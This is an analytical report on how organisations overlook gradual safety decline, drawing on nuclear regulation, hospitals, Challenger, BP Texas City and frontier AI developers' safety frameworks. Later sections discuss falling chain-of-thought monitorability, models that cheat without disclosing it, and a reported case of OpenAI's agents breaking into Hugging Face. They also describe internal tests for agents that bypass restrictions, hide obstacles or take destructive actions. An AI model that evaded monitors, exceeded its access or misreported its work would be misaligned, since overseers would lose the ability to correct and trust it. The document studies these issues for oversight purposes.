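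GAO concluded that the NRC's process was not adequate for detecting early signs of deteriorating safety. It made five recommendations, and the NRC disputed two.

One of the auditors' recommendations was that the NRC develop a method for assessing early signs of decline at a plant, including changes in the operator's approach to safety. The NRC replied that a regulator's job is not to manage plants, and that getting involved in the relevant parts of an operator's business would amount to doing so. The auditors answered that they wanted the NRC to analyse data for changes in performance, not to tell operators how to run their plants.

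The NRC's objection has some merit for managers' attitudes, which are hard to assess without second-guessing their decisions, but little for leak rates or filter changes. The agency seems to have accepted this, because it agreed to its own task force's proposal for action levels triggered by rising leakage. It was willing to watch for a trend in leakage, over which it had just been embarrassed, but it rejected a general method for finding the next indicator that might cause similar trouble.

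The other disputed recommendation was for specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC said its guidance was already sufficient. In autumn 2001 it had suspected that nozzles at Davis-Besse were leaking and had drafted a shutdown order. But it believed it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the reactor down. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit group that follows nuclear safety, said an agency with that standard of proof would probably never order a shutdown.

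The NRC also calculated that running the reactor without an inspection raised the core damage frequency by 5.4 in 100,000 per year, more than five times the increase of 1 in 100,000 that its guidelines for licence changes normally allow. Officials defended the decision to let it run by saying that the extra risk would last only seven weeks. The auditors' consultants thought the risk estimate was too low. The reactor kept running because nobody had settled in advance what the NRC would do if the risk exceeded the limit.

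The NRC began requiring more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion. It also told them to review all of an operator's reports on plant conditions, look for trends and go back five years for recurring problems. These reviews address the failure to combine evidence more directly than any new threshold could. Together with the new lid examinations, they added at least 200 hours of inspection per reactor per year, which matters now that the NRC is cutting inspection hours.

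By March 2004 the NRC had completed 21 of the 51 task force recommendations that GAO was tracking. It had indefinitely postponed one, on how to analyse the risk from parts such as reactor lids, for lack of resources.

GAO returned to the subject in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), which found that oversight had improved but called for better ways to spot declining performance before serious problems developed. GAO asked the NRC to keep evaluating its new methods for assessing safety culture (the priority an organisation gives to safety) and to add methods if needed. It also asked for specific indicators of safety culture that people could track over time and, until those existed, a public list of plants with unresolved problems affecting several areas of their work.

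GAO now records all three recommendations as implemented. The NRC expanded its guidance for assessing safety culture at troubled plants and created the public list, which at first named eight plants. Its response on indicators was weaker. The auditors had asked for trends in the safety culture of particular plants. The NRC added a measure of how well its own safety culture initiative was working, put new questions in its surveys and planned further measures, none of which shows such a trend.

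The leakage indicator still has the same threshold. If another plant had the same readings as Davis-Besse did from 2000 to 2002, its indicator would again be green, and any earlier warning would have to come from the action levels for rising leakage or from an inspector.

The process did better at Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, where the Union of Concerned Scientists judged that it raised warnings early. Because the group is a critic of the NRC, its judgment is good evidence against dismissing coloured ratings altogether. The action matrix can respond to a decline once inspectors have turned what they see into rated findings. At Davis-Besse, inspectors wrote many green findings, but none about the leakage or the boric acid.

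### Coloured reports in hospitals

Hospital managers widely use red, amber and green reports. The usual complaint is that the colours change when nothing has happened, and staff waste effort explaining the changes. This is the opposite of the complaint at Davis-Besse.

The Capital Region of Denmark, which provides health care for 1.7 million people, tracks about 25 measures at its top level of management. One of its 2015 reports showed monthly counts of one type of unwanted incident in mental health care, with months above 10 incidents marked red and the others green. Three months were red, but every month was within the limits of a control chart of the same counts. There was no reason to think anything special had happened in the red months, and asking staff what went wrong in them would have repeated the mistake made at Deming's sugar refinery. If 10 incidents a month is too many, managers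 have to change how the whole service works.

In a second Danish example, a control chart detected a real change. A large university hospital coloured the weekly share of patients with acceptable waiting times green above 75% and red below 61%. Over a year, the control chart gave one signal, in early August, when many staff were on holiday. After analysts calculated separate limits for the holiday period, every week fell within them. Separate limits are reasonable when a change has an obvious cause that ends in September, but they would hide a lasting decline if analysts set new ones for each worse period.

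Some managers object that control charts are too complicated and say they only need to know whether they have met their targets. Shewhart's charts were meant for factory workers with little schooling, so the complexity can't be the whole problem. But the managers have a point about targets, because patients also care whether waiting times are too long.

Reports to the boards of NHS trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals, had the same gap. Their performance charts almost never included error bars or control lines, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (2017), a study summary on the US government's patient safety website. The finding doesn't show how often boards overlooked a decline or responded to a false alarm as a result.

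NHS England responded with a training programme called Making Data Count. Between November 2017 and July 2019, trainers gave a 90-minute session on control charts to the boards of 61 trusts. Evaluators collected board members' feedback, checked whether control charts appeared in the trusts' performance reports, and asked members whether they or their colleagues had behaved differently since the session.

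Those measures are sensible for a training course, but they cover only boards and their paperwork. A trust could replace every coloured table with a control chart and still respond too late, as the NRC did with information it already had. To find out whether patients are safer, a study would have to compare infections, complications or deaths in hospitals with and without the charts.

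## Why do organisations accept worse readings or move the limits?

People can see a decline and still decide, at every step, that it is tolerable. Workers at Davis-Besse photographed the boric acid on the reactor's lid but still put the lid back. Such decisions are seldom reckless. They usually save time or money, and nothing bad happens straight away. The slightly worse condition then becomes the standard for judging the next one.

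### Pressure towards the boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff look for easier ways to do the job to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

Organisations can come to accept worse readings or move the limits without anyone planning it. People vary how they do a job from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and they keep the variations that save effort or money. Over time the work drifts towards the boundary of acceptable performance, and if crossing it is irreversible, an accident may follow.

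Staff often can't tell how close they are to an accident, because hazardous systems have several layers of protection and weakening one has no visible effect. The danger depends on what other people have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments and companies had made separate decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, docking and timetable. Each was trying to save money in their own area and couldn't see the combined effect.

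Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies. If an organisation adds a safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up. A safety campaign counters cost pressure only while it lasts. Rasmussen would rather identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible and let people practise working near it.

The model explains why decline tends to go in one direction, but it is a diagram without units, so it can't predict how fast an organisation will drift. Rasmussen supports it with accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, but these can't show how many organisations under the same pressure stopped short of the boundary.

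### When nothing goes wrong

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in a joint of a booster rocket. NASA had known for years that O-rings were being damaged in flight.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) calls what happened before the launch the *normalisation of deviance*: people repeatedly saw evidence that something was wrong and came to regard it as acceptable. She rejected the common explanation that managers under pressure had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

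The same sequence happened repeatedly. Engineers found damage, NASA formally acknowledged it as a possible danger, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. After each flight, the damage NASA had accepted became the standard for the next review. Vaughan calls this "an incremental descent into poor judgment" in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

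The engineers had reasons for each step. They added heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and their repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* points out that many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so neither O-ring erosion nor the foam debris involved in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 stood out as the danger signal it later seemed to be.

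A safe return was also weaker evidence of safety than it felt. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38%. The erosion measurements were much more informative because they showed damage even when the flight ended safely.

Vaughan found that the people involved followed the rules, according to *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Psych Safety's summary of her book. An audit that checked only whether NASA had followed its procedures would therefore probably have found little wrong. Some engineers warned about the cold before the last launch, but they lacked the data to persuade the managers. By then, NASA expected the engineers to show that flying was unsafe.

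### Comparing each reading only with the last

People at NASA saw the damage and discussed it. With a *shifting baseline*, people may never notice the deterioration, because they compare each reading only with a recent one that had already worsened. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly popularised the idea in 1995, after noticing that each generation of scientists in his field treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal.

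Suppose a factory has 200 overdue maintenance jobs, and the backlog grows by 8% a year. Its managers reset the baseline every year and turn the indicator amber only if the backlog has grown by more than 10% since the previous year.

| Year | Overdue jobs | Change since previous year | Change since year 0 | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | | | Green |
| 1 | 216 | +8% | +8% | Green |
| 2 | 233 | +8% | +17% | Green |
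| 3 | 252 | +8% | +26% | Green |
| 6 | 317 | +8% | +59% | Green |
| 9 | 400 | +8% | +100% | Green |

The backlog after t years is 200 × 1.08^t, but each yearly comparison shows only 8% growth, so the indicator would stay green forever. If the managers had kept year 0 as the baseline and allowed 20% growth, the indicator would have turned amber in year 3.

Random variation makes the problem worse. In the earlier AI test with 1,000 episodes a month, the expected number of failures rises by 0.5 a month, while the difference between two successive counts has a standard deviation of about 4.4. The rise is therefore almost impossible to see by comparing each month with the one before, however many months pass.

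Managers can have a good reason to reset a baseline, for instance if the factory has doubled in size. But a rate, such as overdue jobs per machine, would account for the growth and keep the old readings comparable with new ones.

### What a target does to an indicator

When people's bonuses or reputations depend on an indicator's colour, they have a reason to change the reading without changing the risk, so the indicator may stop measuring the same thing.

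Organisations may put their effort where it will change an indicator's colour. Suppose the aviation regulator in the first example can pay for improvements at one of two equally busy airports. One has 5.3 incursions per 100,000 movements, which the money would reduce to 4.8. The other has 7.5, which the same money would reduce to 6.0. Helping the worse airport would prevent three times as many incursions, but it would stay amber, while the better one would turn green. A regulator judged by its number of green airports will spend the money at the better one.

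People can also change what they count. A country with 52 incursions in a million movements has a rate of 5.2 per 100,000, which is amber. If staff classify three borderline cases as something else, the rate falls to 4.9 and turns green. Each decision might be defensible on its own. Many readings just below a limit and very few just above it suggest that something like this is happening.

Both kinds of behaviour weaken the link between the indicator and safety. The board may then see an improving trend while the risk stays the same or grows. A CUSUM or any other chart of the distorted readings would be distorted too.

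### Texas City: a record injury rate before an explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Liquid overflowed and shot from a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), concluded that the low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of the plant's safety.

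BP's main safety indicator was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, which counted a death the same as any other injury. In July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" rate to a senior executive, two months after a contractor died in a fall and four months after a ruptured pipe caused a $30 million fire. The measures of *process safety*, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, were getting worse.

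| Indicator | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment per year | 399 | 607 |
| Process safety actions closed (target 90%) | 95% | 79% |

Better reporting could explain part of the increase in recorded leaks, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the site's plan for 2005 warned that staff were not reporting all incidents for fear of the consequences. The refinery also ranked 79th of 82 in the country for the share of time its equipment was available to run.

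The injury rate was a poor guide because most injuries come from falls and other everyday accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow. Rasmussen similarly distinguishes frequent, small accidents, which an organisation can monitor by counting injuries, from rare disasters, for which it has to check whether its defences still work.

Normalisation of deviance occurred in the unit that exploded. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the level gauge in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. Operators didn't report this and managers didn't review it. On the day of the explosion, the liquid rose much further.

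Flammable material had also escaped from the same stack at least eight times before. Staff recorded five of these releases as environmental events, and the other three were not in any BP database. The investigators found that only two had led to a safety investigation, although according to the report's summary none were investigated. They didn't claim that anyone had used the environmental label to protect the safety figures, but a manager who looked only at safety incidents would still have missed most of the warnings.

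The refinery's process safety manager said the closure rate for safety actions had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Budget cuts may also have contributed. If the manager was right, the target had helped, and removing it shifted effort elsewhere. But a high closure rate wouldn't have proved the plant was safe. Investigators found that staff had ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without doing them.

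Cost pressure at the refinery closely matched Rasmussen's model. In late 2004 BP asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's head got less than half of it restored. A strategy presented that July relied on staff and procedures instead of new equipment wherever possible. According to the strategy, staff would have to work "within the shrinking margin for human error". The plant also changed managers often, with nine from 1997 onwards. According to consultants who surveyed the workforce, managers found it more acceptable to put off spending on equipment because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch".

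Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, executives had seen plenty of bad news and considered intervening further, but they held back because injury rates had improved. The refinery's business plan of 15 March included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

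The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on sites where those rates were high, so plants where a disaster was possible but injuries were rare received less attention. A separate panel chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker examined all five of BP's US refineries. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the panel also concluded that BP's reliance on injury rates had impaired its view of process safety.

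### How AI developers changed their commitments

An organisation can also weaken the response required when a threshold is crossed, without changing its readings or thresholds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a *frontier safety framework*, a published policy that links capability or risk thresholds to required safeguards.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

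Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, explains that some safeguards in the old policy, including a demanding security standard, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
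- **The political climate.** Governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety regulation had made little progress at the US federal level.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

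The third reason is competition. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It calls these goals public but not binding. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

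TheZvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. But a commitment that depends on competitors matching it is much weaker than the one many people thought Anthropic had made.

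Other developers moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, using evidence up to 3 June. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks in general.

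One of the institute's indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, so the grades partly reflect the institute's own policy views. Its finding about the pledges is easier to check, because anyone can compare successive versions of the companies' policies.

The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for the option of a pause. Their support depends on several leading developers, including some in the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms outsiders could verify. No company had committed to pausing first.

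### When is it right to move a limit?

Limits should change when people learn more about the risk. The NRC based its boundary for reactor scrams on plants that had about twice as many scrams as today's, so there is a good case for tightening it. A limit can also be too strict. Rasmussen suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring a large margin that pressure will wear away unpredictably. Anthropic wrote its first thresholds when language models were little more than chat programs, so some of those thresholds probably no longer make sense.

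Keeping an unworkable rule also does harm. Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. An organisation that quietly reinterprets a rule does more damage than one that openly abandons it, because outsiders keep relying on the rule.

Revising a limit is justified when new evidence changes the estimate of how much harm a given reading implies, or shows that the indicator measures the wrong thing. The evidence should convince somewho gains nothing from the change, and it should support the new limit even when the latest reading is far from the old one. An organisation is drifting if it revises a limit when only the reading or the cost of compliance has changed.

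| Change | Reason given | Evidence that the risk is lower |
|---|---|---|
| NASA accepts more O-ring damage | Repairs and safe returns | Weak, since safe flights were likely even with a serious risk |
| NRC cuts reactor inspections in 2026 | The industry's better record | Some, but plants achieved that record under the fuller inspections |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Ambiguous thresholds, politics and competition | None, and Anthropic doesn't claim any |

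Anthropic's argument is therefore about how to respond to the risk, and it could be right even if the risk has not fallen. If Anthropic paused and less careful developers took the lead, the world might be no safer. The ambiguity of the thresholds supports this argument only weakly. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution, and it could have treated a pause the same way.

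The competitive argument's weakness is that it has no natural stopping point. As long as a rival is close behind, it will justify the next loosening as well as this one. Cost pressure works the same way in Rasmussen's model. Unlike an organisation that drifts without noticing, Anthropic announced the new policy and explained its reasons, but it never stated outright in the announcement that it had dropped the pause commitment.

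Anthropic's safeguards were no weaker just after version 3.0 of its policy than just before. The loosening is visible only in comparison with what the earlier policy promised for more capable models, so outsiders need a record of those promises as a baseline to see how far the company has moved.

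## What do AI developers measure and report now?

AI developers mostly measure how capable their models are, and they promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability level fixed in advance. That level works as a tolerance limit on a key risk indicator (KRI). Developers raise this indicator on purpose, unlike airports, which try to prevent runway incursions. They want their next model to write better code, and a model that writes better code can usually also attack computer networks better.

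Safety can decline in two ways. Capability can rise while safeguards stay the same, or the safeguards and the model's behaviour can get worse while its official capability level stays the same. Most published thresholds concern capability. Declines in safeguards or behaviour appear, if at all, in model reports and research posts.

The threshold scheme can work quickly, as it did for OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after recent internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", the highest level in its framework. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary and linked it to stronger safeguards across training. On 1 September, 25 days after the company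 publicly disclosed the possibility, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold.

### The thresholds of three developers

OpenAI uses two capability levels. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with *High* capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with *Critical* capability could create new ones. In cybersecurity, OpenAI considers a model's capability Critical if, given suitable tools and access, the model can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

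Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains how the safeguards for High models depend on the type of capability.

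| Capability | What High triggers |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | The same, and probably safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls |

The same commentary points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical when it published this version. OpenAI had promised sufficient safeguards but left their content for later. That gives up part of the benefit of a threshold, because the company worked out what Critical requires when it already had a model that might be Critical.

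OpenAI is now revising the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan on 18 August, a month after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitoring alone has a computing overhead of about 20%. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement.

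Anthropic used to sort its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. At ASL-3, the safeguards had to make it highly unlikely that people with realistic resources could consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy did not define an equivalent standard for ASL-4. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. One of its thresholds in 2026 was a sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress.

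Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, they cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company also describes levels of "instrumental reasoning", the kind of planning a model would need to work around human control. Most risks have a single level, so there is no intermediate level equivalent to amber. DeepMind links its levels to standards of security against model theft, but it lists safeguards against misuse only as measures that it "may include". It calls the levels for misaligned models exploratory and sets no criteria for acceptable risk for them.

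A threshold that requires an acceleration to be sustained can only be confirmed after a delay. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, the model will have produced about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate by the time anyone can confirm the crossing. The condition sensibly prevents false alarms from one lucky month, but a developer that waits for confirmation before preparing its safeguards will probably be late.

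### Pairing each risk with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues propose that developers start from a risk tolerance, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity per year, and derive their thresholds from it. They compare this tolerance with the one in US aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance for AI too.

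The developer then chooses a threshold for the key risk indicator (KRI), and risk modelling gives the minimum value for the key control indicator (KCI). In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, needs a specified level of protection against theft to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the KRI threshold, the minimum KCI and the risk tolerance determine the third. If the developer can't reach the required KCI, it has to stop development until it can.

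The pairs can still hide a decline if the developer sets them carelessly. Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to use a model for an attack. The KRI is the share of attack tasks that the model can do, the KCI is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, and 5% of successful requests lead to major damage. Then

expected major attacks per year = 20 × KRI × KCI × 5% = KRI × KCI

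At a KRI of 20% and a KCI of 5%, the result is 0.01, or about a 1% chance of a major attack each year. Suppose the developer tolerates exactly that risk, so it requires a KCI of 5% or better once the KRI reaches 20%, and the next KRI threshold is 50%.

| Tasks the model can do | Attempts that get past safeguards | Chance of a major attack per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | about 1% |
| 35% | 5% | about 1.7% |
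| 49% | 5% | about 2.4% |
| 49% | 2% | about 1% |

The risk more than doubles between the two thresholds, even though the safeguards meet their requirement throughout. To stay within its tolerance, the developer has to set the KCI for the most capable model in the band rather than the least capable, which here means 2% instead of 5%.

Campos and colleagues also want developers to measure both indicators repeatedly, during training and after release. They recommend repeating evaluations after a given increase in training compute and at fixed intervals, because better tools and prompts can make a model more capable after training ends. One of their suggested KCIs is the number of interactions each month in which a user gets around the safeguards, which would produce the kind of series that a CUSUM can monitor. They want developers to watch for changes outside the company too, such as wider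 use of language models by cybercriminals.

They use trends directly for capability. Before training starts, a developer can forecast which thresholds a model will cross by using scaling laws, which relate performance to model size, data and computing power. They give no similar method for a safeguard that is slowly getting weaker. They say thresholds should give a clear signal when an indicator approaches them, but the main task of monitoring is to check whether each KCI still meets its minimum. A filter that must block 98% of attacks would pass whether it blocked 99.5% or 98.1%.

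Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking a test score to a yearly probability of damage is difficult with current methods. They suggest surveying experts about which tasks a model would have to do to help criminals by a given amount. This would make the assumptions visible, but the threshold would still depend on expert guesses about attacks that have not happened.

### How many thresholds are numbers?

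Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on the proposal by Campos and colleagues. The criteria covered risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance, with equal weight for each. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention the practice, to 100%, if it met the highest standard. Firm promises earned more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

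Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%.

The results most relevant to slow decline are about numbers and repetition.

| What the framework should include | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|
| Numerical KRI thresholds | 8 of 12 |
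| Numerical KCI thresholds for deployment safeguards | 12 of 12 |
| How often the company evaluates its models | 7 of 12 |
| Monitoring of risk factors outside the company | 10 of 12 |
| Monitoring for new risks after release | 9 of 12 |

Many thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much is meaningful, so nobody can say how far a model is from the threshold or how fast it is approaching. The developer may have precise scores internally, but outsiders can't check whether "meaningful" means the same thing from one model to the next.

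Companies specified numerical limits for safeguards even less often than for capabilities. None specified, for example, that attacks on its safeguards must succeed less than 1% of the time. This makes gradual weakening hard to spot from outside, because a company with no stated minimum never has to report falling below one.

Two companies scored highly on testing frequency. Anthropic scored 100% because version 2.2 specified evaluations both at fixed time intervals and after increases in compute. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Waiting for a sixfold increase would miss slow changes, so most of the early warning would come from the three-month tests.

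Some commitments also depend on competitors. OpenAI's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy both allowed the company to judge its safeguards by how much risk it added to what others were already causing. This baseline moves with the industry, so if every developer adds only a little risk compared with the rest, each can pass its own test while the total keeps rising.

The scores call for some caution. Some of the researchers also worked on the proposal that supplied the criteria, so a low score partly means that a company doesn't follow their preferred method. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers assessed only what the frameworks promise, so the scores don't account for unpublished monitoring or whether companies keep their promises. The finding about missing numbers is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can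 check it by reading the frameworks.

### Movements between the thresholds

Several measurements moved in 2026 without a capability threshold accounting for the change.

Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It rated this risk "very low" in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the report it published with the model in July 2026, and "low" in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5. Ratings in words show the direction of a change but not its size. To use invented figures, if "very low" meant a risk below 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%, the change could be a rise from 0.09% to 0.11% or from 0.01% to 0.9%. Someone who read only the September card might also find "low" reassuring, even though the rating had risen since July.

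Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude leads is more informative because its dated figures let outsiders see how fast the share is changing as well as its latest level. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. As of September, Anthropic had not met its threshold of a sustained twofold acceleration, so a scheme that responded only to the threshold would have required no action.

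The two statements are compatible, as a simple calculation shows. If the AI does a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast as people did, while the rest goes at the old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If Claude does its 26% share of the work ten times as fast, research goes about 1.3 times as fast as before. Even if that share took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require a share of at least 50%. If the index kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would pass 50% around February 2027.

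This is only a rough guide, because the index measures who leads the work, which may differ from the share of time it takes, and because AI tools also speed up work that people lead. Anthropic could therefore reach a doubling with a smaller share of AI-led work. But unlike the statement "not met", the trend gives a developer a reason to start preparing well before the threshold.

OpenAI reported that Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out while it works, had become less monitorable, which weakened one of the company's safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For instance, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI measures monitorability during training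 and before deployment.

Monitorability, a control indicator, fell in the first model to reach Critical cyber capability. Under the scheme of Campos and colleagues, that rise in capability should have required better results on the safeguard measures.

OpenAI did strengthen other safeguards. It now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools, and it trains them without access to the live internet. Wider monitoring can more than make up for less readable reasoning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company used to monitor half of its models' work and caught 90% of the misbehaviour there, or 45% overall. If it now monitors 95% of the work and catches 80% of the misbehaviour there, it catches 76% overall. An outsider would need the real numbers to know whether OpenAI's monitoring as a whole has improved.

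On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that models have generally become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It proposed requiring every developer to meet criteria focused on monitorability before taking a model past a first shared capability threshold. A worsening control indicator could then block further progress, which is an advance on thresholds that concern capability alone. But the essay gives no monitorability figures and sets no minimum, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

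### A published series, but for capability

OpenAI has published numbers over time for capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes *perplexity* as a common measure for the industry. It shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of pᵢ at each of N steps, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

and a lower value is better. OpenAI's figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct text (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

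According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged as the score fell, though the drop looks small compared with those gains. Anyone setting a limit on perplexity would therefore need a way to tell which small drop brings a dangerous ability. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date for setting one.

Others doubt that the measure should be relied on so heavily. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's head of AI says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki accepts that comparison is difficult and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity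 As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the measure a good candidate for one among several and credits OpenAI with publishing something that helps its competitors.

Even a flawed series of measurements lets people argue about a trend. Oddly, OpenAI published one for its models' capabilities, while its essay on control describes the decline in monitorability only in words.

### Tracking behaviour inside the company

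OpenAI's internal monitoring looks more like a control chart than its public thresholds suggest. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, staff who find a new kind of failure often build a fixed set of tasks to test for it, then run the set on successive generations of models to see whether the problem is getting better or worse. The tests cover agents that bypass explicit restrictions, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or follow unauthorised requests from other agents.

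During reinforcement learning, the company also counts how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at each stage of training. It uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. Of these developers' published practices, this one comes closest to acting on a trend before a capability threshold is reached.

The post doesn't include the counts or the size of increase that would lead to a pause. The decision may be based on good judgement, but no fixed rule binds it in advance.

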